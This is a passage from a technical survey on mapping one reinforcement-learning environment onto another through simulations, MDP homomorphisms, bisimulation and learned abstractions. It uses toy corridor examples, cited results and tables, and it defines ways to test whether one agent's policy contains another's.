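An agent in N can use the weights to follow any policy for M. It keeps track of an imaginary state of M alongside its real state, and at each step it takes the action in N that matches the one the policy would take in the imaginary state. After reaching a new real state $s'$, it draws the new imaginary state $x'$ with probability $w(x', s') / p_N(s' \mid s, a)$. In the example, an agent that arrives in $s_2$ picks $x_1$ or $x_2$ with equal probability. The imaginary states occur with the same probabilities as they would in M, and every step has the same expected reward, so the policy has the same expected return in N as in M.

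The proofs in *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016) construct a strategy for N that keeps track of the state of M. The counterpart of a policy may therefore need memory, even if the original policy depends only on the present state. No memory is needed if each state of N is related to just one state of M, because the agent can then look that state up. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) considers only relations of this kind and notes that the general case needs a more complicated construction.

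Every policy of M therefore has an equally good counterpart in N, and N's best value is at least as high as M's. But a policy of N may have no equally good counterpart in M. In the jump corridor, "always go right" is still worth 0.9 from cell 1, but jumping is worth 1, so an agent that carries over M's best policy has a regret of 0.1. The regret could be much larger if the extra option were better. An agent trained in the jump corridor would probably learn to jump, in which case its behaviour in cell 1 wouldn't contain the behaviour of an agent trained in M, even though the simulation is exact.

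A simulation also doesn't have to cover all of N. For example, a simulation is still valid if it pairs each cell of M with the same cell of the coin corridor only when the coin is on the right. It just doesn't apply to episodes with the coin on the left.

Besides returns, simulation preserves some statements about safety. *Flow Faster*, a paper on algorithms for checking simulations, notes that simulations preserve the "safe" formulas of a logic for reasoning about random processes. For example, if related states agree on what counts as a hazard, and no policy in N can enter one with a probability above 0.1, then no policy in M can either, because a policy that did would have a counterpart in N. A guarantee about the simple process M doesn't extend to the rich process N, where jump might land the agent in the hazard.

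Simulation is the right choice when N adds options to M and the question is whether M's behaviour remains possible there.

### Actions that last several steps

All of these relations match one step in N to one step in M, so they can't match a single move in M to a long sequence of motor commands in N. Agre and Horswill mention a stronger form of reduction in which an action of M can stand for a whole policy in N, but they don't develop it, because it requires adding memory to the agent.

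Ravindran and Barto handle long actions with semi-Markov decision processes (SMDPs), in which an action can take any number of steps. A long action is usually an option, which is a policy together with a rule for where it can start and when it stops. The conditions for an SMDP homomorphism are the same as before, except that they must hold separately for each duration $k$:

$$p_M(y, k \mid f(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{s' :\, f(s') = y} p_N(s', k \mid s, a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_M(f(s), g_s(a), k) = r_N(s, a, k).$$

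Suppose the agent in N moves half a cell per step, with a discount factor of $\sqrt{0.9}$ per step. The option "keep going right until the next cell" takes two steps, so it matches a move in M if M's moves also last two steps. If sand on the floor makes the option take three steps in one place, a reward at the end is multiplied by about 0.85 instead of 0.9. M then needs a three-step move in the same place.

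Ravindran and Barto also relax the requirement that the map cover the whole environment. In one of their examples, an agent has to collect an object from each of five similar rooms and then reach a central corridor. The whole problem has no useful homomorphism, but a partial homomorphism, whose conditions apply only inside the rooms, maps all five to a single room. The agent can then use one option, "get the object and leave", in every room. A partial map is often a more realistic aim than a full one, since two environments may share a task and nothing else.

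### Maps that preserve less than the dynamics

If the aim is only to carry over a good policy, the transition probabilities don't have to match exactly. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, replace exact matching with matching on average. For each state of M, they choose weights over the states of N. Let $W$ be the matrix of these weights, with one row for each state of M. Fix a policy in each process, and let $P_M$ and $P_N$ be the resulting transition matrices and $r_M$ and $r_N$ the expected rewards. The condition is

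$$P_M W = W P_N \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_M = W r_N.$$

An agent that starts in the weighted mixture of states is still in a mixture with the same weights after a step, whichever merged state it reaches. Zhao and colleagues prove that the values in M are then the weighted averages of the values in N.

The variant lamp corridor meets this condition for the policy "always go right", with weights of 0.5 on lit and 0.5 on dark. This is why the value of cell 2 to an agent without a lamp sensor was the average of its lit and dark values. To conclude that the best policies of M and N correspond, Zhao and colleagues need a single way of matching policies that meets the condition for every policy of N, including those that react to the lamp. This requirement is still strictly weaker than a homomorphism.

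Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*, go further and allow merged processes that aren't Markov at all. They merge pairs of a state and an action if the best returns from those pairs differ by at most $\varepsilon$. In their terms, the map is Q-uniform. Averaging over the merged pairs, with any weights, produces an artificial MDP. The agent solves that MDP and lifts its best policy to the original environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the lifted policy loses at most

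$$\frac{4\varepsilon}{(1 - \gamma)^2}.$$

One of Majeed and Hutter's examples is a grid that is nearly symmetrical about a diagonal. In one cell, moving up leads to a neighbour worth 3.74 and moving down leads to a neighbour worth 3.01. Majeed and Hutter swap the effects of the two actions, then add $0.73\gamma$ to the reward for up and subtract it from the reward for down. The cell no longer behaves like its mirror image, so a homomorphism can't merge the two, but a Q-uniform map still can because the return from each action is unchanged.

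The guarantee is weak unless $\varepsilon$ is very small. With a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee only limits the loss to $400\varepsilon$. In the variant lamp corridor, dropping the lamp merges pairs whose best returns differ by about 0.01, so the bound is about 4, even though no policy there can earn more than 1. The actual loss is 0 because "always go right" remains the best policy.

Majeed and Hutter also consider merging states that have similar best values, whatever their best actions are. These maps have no comparable guarantee. In the coin corridor, for example, suppose the map merges the two middle states, which are both worth 1, and keeps all the other states apart. A deterministic policy has to choose one direction for the merged state. If it chooses right and the coin is on the left, the agent goes to cell 3, turns back towards the coin, reaches the middle and goes right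 again, repeating this forever and earning nothing.

### Realizable abstractions

*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) combines long actions with inexact matching. Each state of M stands for a block of states in N, such as a room. An action of M is a prediction of how much reward the agent can collect before it leaves the block, which block it can reach next, and how soon. The action is realizable if some option in N matches the prediction, exactly or nearly, from every state where the agent might enter the block.

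More precisely, let $\tilde V$ be the predicted reward within the block and $V_o(s)$ the reward that option $o$ actually collects from entry state $s$. Let $\tilde h(y)$ and $h_o(y \mid s)$ be the predicted and actual probabilities of leaving for block $y$, discounted for the time it takes. The option realizes the action with errors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ if, for every entry state $s$ and every other block $y$,

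$$(1 - \gamma)\big(\tilde V - V_o(s)\big) \le \alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde h(y) - h_o(y \mid s) \le \beta.$$

Like a simulation, these conditions only limit how far N can fall short of the prediction, so they have the same weakness. An M that predicts no reward and no movement is trivially realizable. Cipollone and colleagues therefore add a condition in the opposite direction. An abstraction is admissible if, for every option in N, some action of M predicts at least as much. In the jump corridor, M is perfectly realizable because the agent can do everything M predicts, but it isn't admissible because no action of M predicts anything as good as jumping.

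When both conditions hold, the options that realize M's best policy add up to a nearly optimal policy for N. If M has $n$ states and a discount factor of $\bar\gamma$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1 - \gamma)^2} + \frac{\beta n}{(1 - \gamma)^2 (1 - \bar\gamma)}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the number of states in N, so N can be infinite. But the bound is still loose. With three states and both discount factors at 0.9, it is $100\alpha + 3000\beta$. It is most useful when both errors are 0, in which case the policy is optimal.

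Where the agent enters a block can matter a lot. In one of Cipollone and colleagues' grids, the exit from a room is 11 steps from one entry state and 21 from another. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward at the exit is worth 0.57 from the nearer state and 0.34 from the farther one, so no single prediction is accurate for both. To reduce this error, Cipollone and colleagues let M's predictions depend on the previous block as well as the current one. This helps if the agent reaches the two entry states from different rooms, but if it reaches both from the same room, the analyst has to divide the blocks differently or accept a larger error.

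Cipollone and colleagues prove that every homomorphism, including every bisimulation that merges states within an MDP, is an admissible and perfectly realizable abstraction. They also prove that some such abstractions are not homomorphisms. The more general relation is useful when one move in M corresponds to many in N. When each move in M corresponds to one in N, a homomorphism is easier to check, and the analyst doesn't have to find an option for every action.

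The table shows the direction in which the relation provides guarantees about what an agent can do. Lifting always takes a policy from M to N.

| Relation | Direction | What it preserves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | M to N | Reaching a goal | Both environments must be deterministic |
| Homomorphism | Both | Best policies, and the value of every lifted policy | Every state and action of N needs an exact match |
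| Bisimulation | Both | Best values, and policies that treat related states alike | Exact matches, and actions must keep their names |
| Probabilistic simulation | M to N | The return of every policy of M | No upper limit on what N offers; the agent may need memory |
| SMDP homomorphism | Both | The same as a homomorphism, for long actions | Durations must match too |
| Matching on average | Both | Weighted averages of values | One set of weights must work for every policy of N |
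| Q-uniform map | Both | Nearly optimal policies | The analyst needs N's best returns, which usually means solving N |
| Realizable and admissible abstraction | Both | Nearly optimal policies made of options | Every action of M needs an option in N that works from all entry states |

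## Finding the map, or showing that none exists

A program can find an exact map between two small environments with known probabilities, or prove that none exists. If an environment is large or known only from recorded experience, researchers usually train a neural network to serve as the map. This map is approximate, and finding its errors takes separate work.

### Partition refinement

The exact method for homomorphisms and bisimulations is partition refinement. It keeps states together until some difference in reward or dynamics forces them apart:

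1. Put two states in the same group if every action has the same expected reward in both.
2. Choose a group and calculate the probability that each action in each state leads into it.
3. Split any group whose members have different probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no choice of group causes a split.

*Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) defines a refinement as a partition whose groups each lie inside an old group. Groups never merge, so the procedure has to stop, at the latest when every state is in its own group. It also never separates two bisimilar states, because they have equal rewards and equal probabilities of entering every group formed so far. Two states that end up in different groups are therefore not bisimilar.

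The lamp corridor has six states, two for each cell. We assume that once the agent reaches cell 3, it stays there and earns nothing more. Only a move to the right from cell 2 earns a reward, so step 1 puts the two versions of cell 2 in one group and the other four states in another. A move to the right from cell 1 leads into the cell 2 group with probability 1, and from cell 3 with probability 0, so the group of four splits into cell 1 and cell 3. No group splits after that. The three groups have the same transitions and rewards as the three cells of M, so the procedure has found the map that drops the lamp.

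In the variant, a lit lamp makes one in ten moves to the right fail:

| State | Expected reward for moving right | Probability that moving right leads to "cell 2, lit" |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, lit | 0 | 0.45 |
| Cell 1, dark | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cell 2, lit | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Cell 2, dark | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 3, lit or dark | 0 | 0 |

Step 1 now separates the two versions of cell 2, because their rewards differ. Choosing "cell 2, lit" in step 2 then separates the two versions of cell 1 from each other and from cell 3. The two versions of cell 3 stay together, so there are five groups, but M has only three states. Rematching the actions doesn't help, because a move that earns 0.9 on average has no counterpart in M, where every move earns 0 or 1. No exact map onto M exists.

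Running the procedure on the states of N and M together leaves only cell 3 of M with a match in N, because one small difference spreads. Step 1 groups cell 2 of M with "cell 2, dark", since moving right earns 1 in both. But cell 1 of M always leads into that group, while "cell 1, dark" leads into it only half the time, so cell 1 of M has no match. Cell 2 of M then loses its match too, because moving left from it leads to a state that no longer matches anything in N.

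The standard procedure compares actions by name, so it misses the reflection in the coin corridor and returns five groups. To find the reflection, the analyst can compare the set of outcomes available in each state and ignore which action produces which outcome. The two middle states then merge, and so do the two far ends, leaving three groups that match M.

Partition refinement is relatively fast. *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023) gives its running time as $O(m \log |S| + m \log |A|)$, where $m$ is the size of the process, $|S|$ the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. The algorithm often runs out of memory before running time becomes a problem. To avoid this, *Distributed Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2022) divides the states among several computers, which exchange messages about their parts.

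Allowing a tolerance makes the procedure less brittle. *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation* (2021) does this for processes without actions. It keeps two states together if the differences between their probabilities of entering each group add up to no more than a chosen tolerance. If the policy in the variant corridor is fixed to "always go right", the agent reaches cell 3 from "cell 2, lit" with probability 0.9 and stays in cell 2 with probability 0.1. From "cell 2, dark", these probabilities are 1 and 0. The differences add up to 0.2, and the same holds for cell 1, so a tolerance of 0.2 restores the three groups. The drawback is that state A can be close to B and B close to C while A and C are too far apart, and then more than one grouping is acceptable.

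### Checking a simulation

For a one-way simulation, the program works with pairs of states instead of groups. It starts with every pair of a state $x$ of M and a state $s$ of N, then deletes each pair in which $x$ has an action that $s$ can't match. Deleting one pair can leave another without a match, so the program repeats the check until a full pass deletes nothing. If every state of M is still in at least one pair, N simulates M.

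Matching an action means finding weights that divide the probabilities of M's next states among the next states of N, which is a maximum-flow problem. Each next state of M sends out flow equal to its probability, and this flow can go only to next states of N that are still its partners. Each next state of N can receive at most its own probability. Suitable weights exist exactly when all the flow can reach N's states.

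In the variant lamp corridor, only "cell 2, dark" offers the reward of 1 that cell 2 of M requires, so every other partner of cell 2 is ruled out. Cell 1 of M has an action that always leads to cell 2, so any partner of cell 1 needs an action that reaches "cell 2, dark" with probability 1. But that probability is only 0.5 from "cell 1, dark" and 0.45 from "cell 1, lit", so cell 1 has no partners left. Cell 2 then loses its last partner too, because moving left from cell 2 leads to cell 1. N therefore doesn't simulate M if expected rewards must match exactly.

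In the jump corridor, each cell of M stays paired with the cell of the same number. Running the check in the opposite direction deletes the pair for cell 1, since nothing in M matches the jump.

The running time depends mainly on the number of pairs. A thousand states in M and a million in N make a billion pairs, and the program may have to test each one many times, for several combinations of actions. *Flow Faster* reduces the repetition with parametric maximum flow, which reuses earlier flow calculations after a deletion. It also covers a looser relation in which N can match one action of M with a random mixture of its own actions. Computing this relation requires linear programming but still takes only polynomial time.

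### Training a network to find the map

Both procedures need the transition probabilities, and neither is practical when states are camera images. Work from 2020 to 2023 replaced the exact conditions with a loss, a number that training reduces. The loss is small when the conditions nearly hold on recorded experience.

Van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020), in *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms*, train a network $f$ that turns each state into a list of numbers. Other networks predict the effect $e$ of an action on that list and the reward $\hat r$. For a recorded move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the loss is

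$$\tfrac12 \lVert f(s') - (f(s) + e) \rVert^2 + \tfrac12 (r - \hat r)^2 + \sum_{n} \max\!\Big(0,\; \epsilon - \tfrac12 \lVert f(n) - (f(s) + e) \rVert^2\Big).$$

The first two terms correspond to the conditions on transitions and rewards. The sum over a few other states $n$ from the same recording penalises the network if any of them lies too close to the predicted next state.

Without that sum, the network can achieve a low loss by mapping every state to the same point, which is known as collapse. The next state is then always predictable, and the error in reward can also be small. If one move in a hundred earns a reward of 1, predicting 0.01 every time gives a mean squared error of only about 0.01.

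Van der Pol and colleagues tested the method on a task in which an agent sees a room as an image, picks up a key and takes it to a corner. They trained the network on 1,000 random runs, planned a policy in the learned process, and measured the average number of steps to reach new goals, with a limit of 100. With the full loss, the agent took about 7.6 steps. Without the sum, the map collapsed and was nearly useless, and the agent took 86 steps. With a network trained to reconstruct the image, it took 10. An agent that learned a policy directly took 10 steps on its training goals but 67 on new ones.

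They also prove that the map is an exact homomorphism if the loss reaches zero, the environment is deterministic, and the data contain every state and action. In practice the loss doesn't quite reach zero, because a randomly chosen state $n$ is sometimes the true next state. The random choice of $n$ can also separate states that a good map should merge, which matters more for comparing environments. If the lamp alternated between lit and dark, for example, the sum would push the two versions of a cell apart whenever one served as $n$ for the other. The loss is better at recovering the layout of an environment than at discarding irrelevant detail. In a task with pictures of clothing, the network learned a clear grid of positions but didn't line up the grids for different garments.

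A simpler idea is to merge actions that lead to the same place. In a corridor, moving left from cell 6 and moving right from cell 4 both lead to cell 5, so they have the same value if the reward depends only on where the agent arrives. Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Using Forwards-Backwards Models to Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, choose one standard action, such as "right". One network predicts where a move leads, and another works backwards to the state from which "right" would have led there. The agent then only has to learn values for "right".

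The method gives an exact homomorphism if the environment is deterministic and a suitable earlier state always exists. M fails the second condition because no move to the right leads to cell 1. In a 54-cell maze, 13 cells had this problem. Mavor-Parker and colleagues treated them separately and still cut the number of values from 216 to 67.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues then tried five MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games that are partly random and have many such borders. Scores were scaled so that 1 is DQN's score after 2.5 million frames. After 250,000 frames, their agent scored 0.30 in Asterix against DQN's 0.09, and 0.11 in Seaquest against 0.03. In the other three games the two agents scored about the same. Averaged over games and training settings, the improvement was almost fourfold, but DQN had the higher average peak score in all five games. The researchers attribute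 the lower peaks to the broken assumptions, which is plausible because a slightly wrong map can speed up early learning and still limit the final policy.

Robots usually have continuous actions, such as the force on a joint. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 2023) extends homomorphisms to this case and learns the map and the policy together. The loss combines prediction errors with a bisimulation metric, so that the distance between two states reflects how differently they behave. Over 14 simulated control tasks with camera images, one version of the method did slightly better than DrQ-v2, the strongest earlier algorithm tested, and another did about as well. The gains came from tasks with clear symmetries, such as swinging up a pendulum. On running tasks, the method matched DrQ-v2 or did slightly worse.

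The pendulum can also be used to check the map itself. Reversing the angle, the speed and the force gives an equivalent situation, and the learned map sent the best actions in these mirrored situations to the same abstract action. This is better evidence for a map than a high score, because an agent can reach a high score in other ways.

### Two methods from 2026

These three methods all find a simplified version of a single environment, but comparing two given environments requires a map from one to the other.

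*ASPECT* (Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana, April 2026) uses a language model to find the map. Suppose an agent has learned to pick up a blue box and avoid a green ball, and now has to pick up a yellow toy duck. At each step the system describes the scene in words, and the language model rewrites the description in terms of the old task, turning the duck into a blue box. An image generator redraws the scene to match the new description, keeping the layout, and the old policy acts on the redrawn image. The steps from the original scene to the redrawn image map states of N to states of M.

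Palattuparambil and colleagues define an exact match as a homomorphism that changes what objects are but not where they are or what the actions do. ASPECT could therefore replace the coin in the coin corridor with another object, but it couldn't use the reflection, which swaps left and right.

They compared ASPECT with the old policy used unchanged and with the same policy after further training on the new task. The short training lasted between 10,000 and 50,000 steps, and the full training continued until the policy stopped improving. The figures are successes out of 10, averaged over five runs:

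| New task | Old policy | Short training | ASPECT | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D room, new object | 2.8 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| 2D grid, new object | 0.0 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Fragile objects, weights swapped | 2.8 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| 3D room, old target now to be avoided | 2.8 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| 2D grid, old target now to be avoided | 0.0 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 9.8 |

Two other transfer methods almost never succeeded in the 3D room, even though they practised on the new tasks. When the blue box became the object to avoid, the unchanged policy still picked it up 8.2 times out of 10. ASPECT picked it up 0.2 times out of 10, because the language model turned the box into a green ball.

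The system had help, though, because the descriptions came from a template filled in with the true type and position of each object. In a further test, a vision model wrote the descriptions and ASPECT did equally well, but the vision model still received the positions, and the researchers had faulty descriptions redone. The language model also picks the match from a description of the two tasks, and nothing in the system checks that the matched objects behave alike, so a duck would still be matched to a blue box even if it were too heavy to lift.

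Palattuparambil and colleagues prove that the loss in value is at most $2LQ\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the redrawn state, $L$ limits how fast the policy changes from one state to another, and $Q$ is the largest possible return. The generator sometimes left the object out of the image, which makes $\varepsilon$ large and the bound of little use.

Deng and Hanna, in *BIFROST* (July 2026), learn the map from paired recordings. M is a simulator and N is usually a real robot. They record the robot, set the simulator to the same visible starting position, and replay the same actions, which gives a pair of matching observation sequences. A network then learns to encode the history of observations and actions from either environment. Its three losses penalize errors in predicting the robot's reward, errors in predicting the next encoding, and differences between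 the predictions from the two halves of a pair. Deng and Hanna then freeze the network, train a policy on its encodings in the simulator, and run that policy on the robot without further training.

The tests used mazes, where a second simulator took the robot's place, and a cheap robot arm. The arm had to push a T-shaped block into position or move to match a photograph.

| Method | Maze from above, success | Maze from robot's camera, success | Pushing the block, success | Matching a photograph, joint error |
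|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator policy used directly | 19% | 3% | 18% | 10.4° |
| Training on target data only | 46% | 16% | 25% | 9.2° |
| Separate corrections for images and physics | 67% | 34% | 42% | 8.2° |
| Imitating expert runs from both environments | 59% | 37% | 33% | 9.2° |
| Reinforcement learning on the pooled data | 63% | 17% | 28% | 11.8° |
| BIFROST | 68% | 50% | 50% | 7.6° |

Reinforcement learning on the pooled data used the same recordings as BIFROST, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating the effect of the map. The clearest gain is in the maze seen from the robot's camera, measured over ten runs. On the real arm, the results come from only three runs, and BIFROST's lead over the best alternative is about as large as the variation between runs.

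A further test in that maze shows that a map can have a low loss and still be wrong. Deng and Hanna changed the third loss so that only the averages of the two predictions had to agree. The return in the simulator rose slightly, from 0.47 to 0.51, but the return in the target environment fell by about half, from 0.25 to 0.13. They argue that this happened because the network could still encode which environment it was in through the spread of its predictions, which the changed loss did not constrain.

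Pairing by time also has a weakness. If the real gripper closes on an object and the simulated one slips, the two recordings no longer correspond, but training still pulls their encodings together.

### Choosing among candidate maps

Sometimes the analyst can list the possible maps in advance. Ravindran and Barto, in *Relativized Options* (2003), consider an agent that has learned to fetch an object in one room and then has to do it in others, which are rotated or reflected copies. There are eight candidate transformations per room. The agent gives each a probability of 1/8 and updates these as it moves. If candidate $h$ consists of the state map $f$ and action maps $g_s$, a move from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ changes its probability to

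$$P_{\text{new}}(h) = \frac{p_M\big(f(s') \mid f(s), g_s(a)\big)\, P_{\text{old}}(h)}{\text{the sum of the same product over all candidates}}.$$

In the coin corridor, the candidate maps are "leave everything as it is" and "reflect". Suppose an agent that can't see the coin moves right from the middle and the episode continues. Under the first map, that move should have ended the episode, so after a single move the probability of that map falls to 0 and the probability of the reflection rises to 1.

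In Ravindran and Barto's rooms, where moves did not always have their intended effect, the agent usually identified the right transformation within a few updates. It learned the whole task about as fast as an agent given the transformations from the start.

The rule breaks down when no candidate is exact. If a move to the right from the middle fails because the floor is slippery, both candidates get probability 0, since moves in M never fail, and the formula divides by zero. Even when another candidate still has a positive probability, a correct map that reaches 0 stays there. Ravindran and Barto therefore replace any probability below 0.01 with 0.01. One slip then leaves both candidates at 0.5, and a later move can distinguish them.

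The test used a game with 40 candidates per room, where the agent also had to work out which of several robots was chasing it. No room matched the training room exactly, and the old policy did very badly unless the agent kept adjusting it. In one room, the weight of the right candidate rose to nearly 1 after about a thousand updates. Another room had no chasing robot, so no candidate was right. The weights there swung back and forth, and when they did settle, it wasn't always on the same candidate. Because the weights always add up to 1, some candidate will lead even if all are wrong, so it is useful to repeat the selection from several starting points.

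Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, search for a change to the environment instead. In their example, an observer expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it makes a detour first. Their program lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, and the detour remains. The program then removes the need for fuel and retrains the taxi again. This time it goes straight to the passenger, because the detour was a trip to the petrol station.

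The program tries combinations of such changes from smallest to largest and stops at the first one that produces the expected policy. In the jump corridor, it would find that removing the jump makes the agent walk right, as in M. This identifies the jump as the part of N that a map onto M must account for.

The search is slow because every attempt requires more training. In tests on 12 environments, Finkelstein and colleagues limited the search to three changes. They saved time by starting from the previous policy and testing changes in batches, but missed some explanations as a result. The answer also depends on the learning algorithm, because the search compares what agents learn in the changed environments.

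### Detecting a bad map

Collapse is fairly easy to detect. The analyst can check that the map keeps apart states that must differ, such as cells 1 and 2 of the corridor. Another good test is to plan in the learned process and run the resulting policy in the original environment, as the 86 steps in van der Pol and colleagues' experiment show.

A map that is correct only on the states in the data is harder to notice. Suppose all the recordings from the coin corridor have the coin on the right. The map that ignores the coin and keeps the cell number then fits every recorded move. It is wrong in every episode with the coin on the left, and more data of the same kind would not reveal this. Recordings of an agent that always goes right have a similar gap, since they contain no moves to the left.

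Deng and Hanna warn that as a policy learns, it may reach states outside the paired recordings, where the encodings are unreliable, and exploit the errors. The analyst should list which states and actions the data cover and test the map on recordings from different starting positions and a different policy. Where there are no data, the analyst should report the map as undefined.

The analyst can also bias the result by choosing the map after seeing the policies. Suppose the agent in the coin corridor always goes right. Under the reflection map, it behaves differently from the agent in M whenever the coin is on the left, but under the map that ignores the coin, the two agree everywhere. An analyst hoping for a match might prefer the second map, but it fails the homomorphism conditions, which can be checked without looking at either policy.

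That check isn't enough if several maps pass it. A square room with the goal in the centre can have eight exact maps onto itself, one for each rotation or reflection. Trying all eight and reporting the best match gives two unrelated policies eight chances to look alike. The analyst should choose the map, or list the candidates and set the rule for choosing among them, before looking at what the agents do. Ravindran and Barto's rule is suitable because it scores each candidate only on how well it predicts the moves.

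## Carrying a policy across the map and testing for containment

To compare two agents trained in different environments, the analyst uses the map between the environments to turn a policy for one into a policy for the other, and then checks whether the second agent behaves that way.

### Lifting and restriction

Lifting, as described for homomorphisms, takes a policy from M to N through the map. A policy for M can have many lifted versions, because actions of N that correspond to the same action of M can share its probability in any proportion. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient*, give the condition that all of them meet. For every state $s$ of N and every action $b$ of M,

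$$\sum_{a :\, g_s(a) = b} \pi_N(a \mid s) = \pi_M(b \mid f(s)).$$

The analyst can also use the condition to test whether a trained policy is a lifted version of M's policy, by adding up the trained policy's probabilities in each state and comparing the totals with M's.

Sums like this don't work for continuous actions, because any single action usually has probability zero. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues use sets of actions instead, but their proof that values carry over covers only deterministic policies, where lifting means picking one matching action in each state. Panangaden and colleagues later proved that stochastic policies also have lifted versions with the same values.

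Lifting takes more work when one action of M stands for many steps in N. Cipollone and colleagues treat each state of M as a block of states in N and turn M's policy into a set of options, one for each pair of previous and current block. An option starts when the agent enters the current block and stops when it leaves. They find each option by solving a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises one reward while keeping its totals for other rewards above set minimums. Two agents can carry out the same policy for M by quite different routes through a block, so the analyst should compare which blocks they visit and how soon, rather than their individual steps.

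Restriction takes a policy from N to M. It requires a slice, which is a part of N that is an exact copy of M. In each state of M, the restricted policy does what the original policy does in the copy of that state. In the coin corridor, the three states with the coin on the right form a slice. "Go to the coin" and "always go right" are different policies in N, but both restrict to "always go right" in M.

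An environment can have a slice without an exact map, or an exact map without a slice. The lamp corridor has an exact map onto M but no slice, because the lamp keeps changing and the agent can't stay among the lit states. The jump corridor has a slice, made up of its three cells and the actions left and right, but no exact map. Restricting a policy to that slice can lose information. Suppose an agent in cell 1 jumps with probability 0.9 and goes right with probability 0.1. M has no jump, so only the 0.1 is left. Rescaling it to 1 gives "always go right", which hides what the agent usually does, so it is better to report the missing 0.9.

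When N has no slice, the analyst can try to carry N's policy down through $f$, using the sum above to calculate M's probabilities. This works only if N's policy treats all merged states alike. For example, if an agent in the lamp corridor goes right when the lamp is lit and left when it is dark, its policy gives two conflicting actions for cell 1. Majeed and Hutter require a similar condition, which they call policy uniformity, for the values of an arbitrary policy to carry over exactly.

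### Four meanings of containment

The claim that N's policy contains M's can mean any of the following:

1. **Full match.** In every state of N that the map covers, N's policy gives the actions corresponding to $b$ the same total probability that M's policy gives to $b$.
2. **Slice match.** The same equality holds, but only in a slice.
3. **Trajectory match.** The agents start in corresponding states. After the analyst applies the map to every state and action, the runs of N's agent have the same probabilities as the runs of M's agent.
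4. **Return match.** The agents start in corresponding states and have the same expected return.

If the map is a homomorphism that leaves the slice unchanged, a full match implies the other three. A trajectory match implies a return match, because a homomorphism preserves expected rewards. A slice match implies a trajectory match only for episodes that start in the slice and stay there.

The coin corridor example distinguishes most of these meanings. M's policy is "always go right", the map is the reflection map, and both agents start in the middle. The coin is equally likely to be at either end.

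| Policy in the coin corridor | Full match | Slice match | Trajectory match | Return match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, 1 |
| Always go right | No | Yes | No | No, 0.5 |
| Go to the coin from the middle, but away from it at the far end | No | No | Yes | Yes, 1 |

The policy "go to the coin" is M's policy lifted through the reflection map. The policy "always go right" matches it on the slice, which contains three of the six states, and differs from it in every other state where the agent has a choice.

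The policy in the last row looks perfect in every episode, because it collects the coin on its first move and never reaches the far end. If someone starts it at the far end, it pushes against the wall forever and earns nothing. Recordings of ordinary runs can therefore support at most a trajectory match. To establish a full match, researchers have to place the agent in states it wouldn't reach by itself.

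An agent can also produce the right trajectories for a different reason. In the lamp corridor, one policy goes right when the lamp is lit and left when it is dark. The lamp is lit with probability 0.5 at each step, so the agent's moves have the same probabilities as those of an agent in M that tosses a coin in every cell. The two have a trajectory match, and both have an expected return of 0.65 from cell 1. But in each state of N, the lamp-watching agent chooses one direction with probability 1, while the lifted coin-tossing policy chooses each direction with probability 0.5. If the lamp were stuck on, the lamp-watching agent would always go right.

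A return match is weaker still. Suppose an agent in cell 1 of the jump corridor jumps with probability 9/19 and otherwise pushes against the wall. Its expected return $v$ satisfies

$$v = \tfrac{9}{19} + \tfrac{10}{19} \times 0.9\, v,$$

so $v = 0.9$. This is exactly what "always go right" earns in M, but the agent never even enters cell 2.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach*, prove a similar ordering for two policies in the same MDP. Their result applies here once the analyst has lifted M's policy to N. If the two policies have the same action probabilities, they move between states with the same probabilities. They then visit any given state equally often, and so have the same value in every state and the same expected return.

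The step from visits to values assumes that rewards depend only on states. Suppose an agent could get from cell 1 to cell 2 by walking or hopping, and hopping reduced the reward by 0.1. A walker and a hopper would visit the same cells at the same times but earn different returns. Zhang and colleagues consider such cases uncommon, but they do occur, for example when actions use energy. Recording actions as well as states avoids the problem.

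Zhang and colleagues also tried turning each kind of equality into a distance, averaged over the states of some 5 × 5 grids. In one grid, the distance between action probabilities did not reflect how much the outcomes differed, because it gave a decisive state no more weight than any other. A claim that two agents agree in 95% of states is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which states make up the other 5%. In another grid, the distance between returns did not capture clear differences in behaviour. For example, an agent that goes up first and one that goes right first both need eight moves to cross a 5 × 5 grid from corner to corner. The distance between transition probabilities distinguished the two policies in every grid.

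### What a map allows a lifted policy to achieve

A lifted policy has to treat merged states alike, so the choice of map limits how good it can be. In their framework for this, Vereecken and colleagues assume that the two tasks have the same actions, so lifting a policy just means copying it from each abstract state to the states that map to it. They call the result a derived policy.

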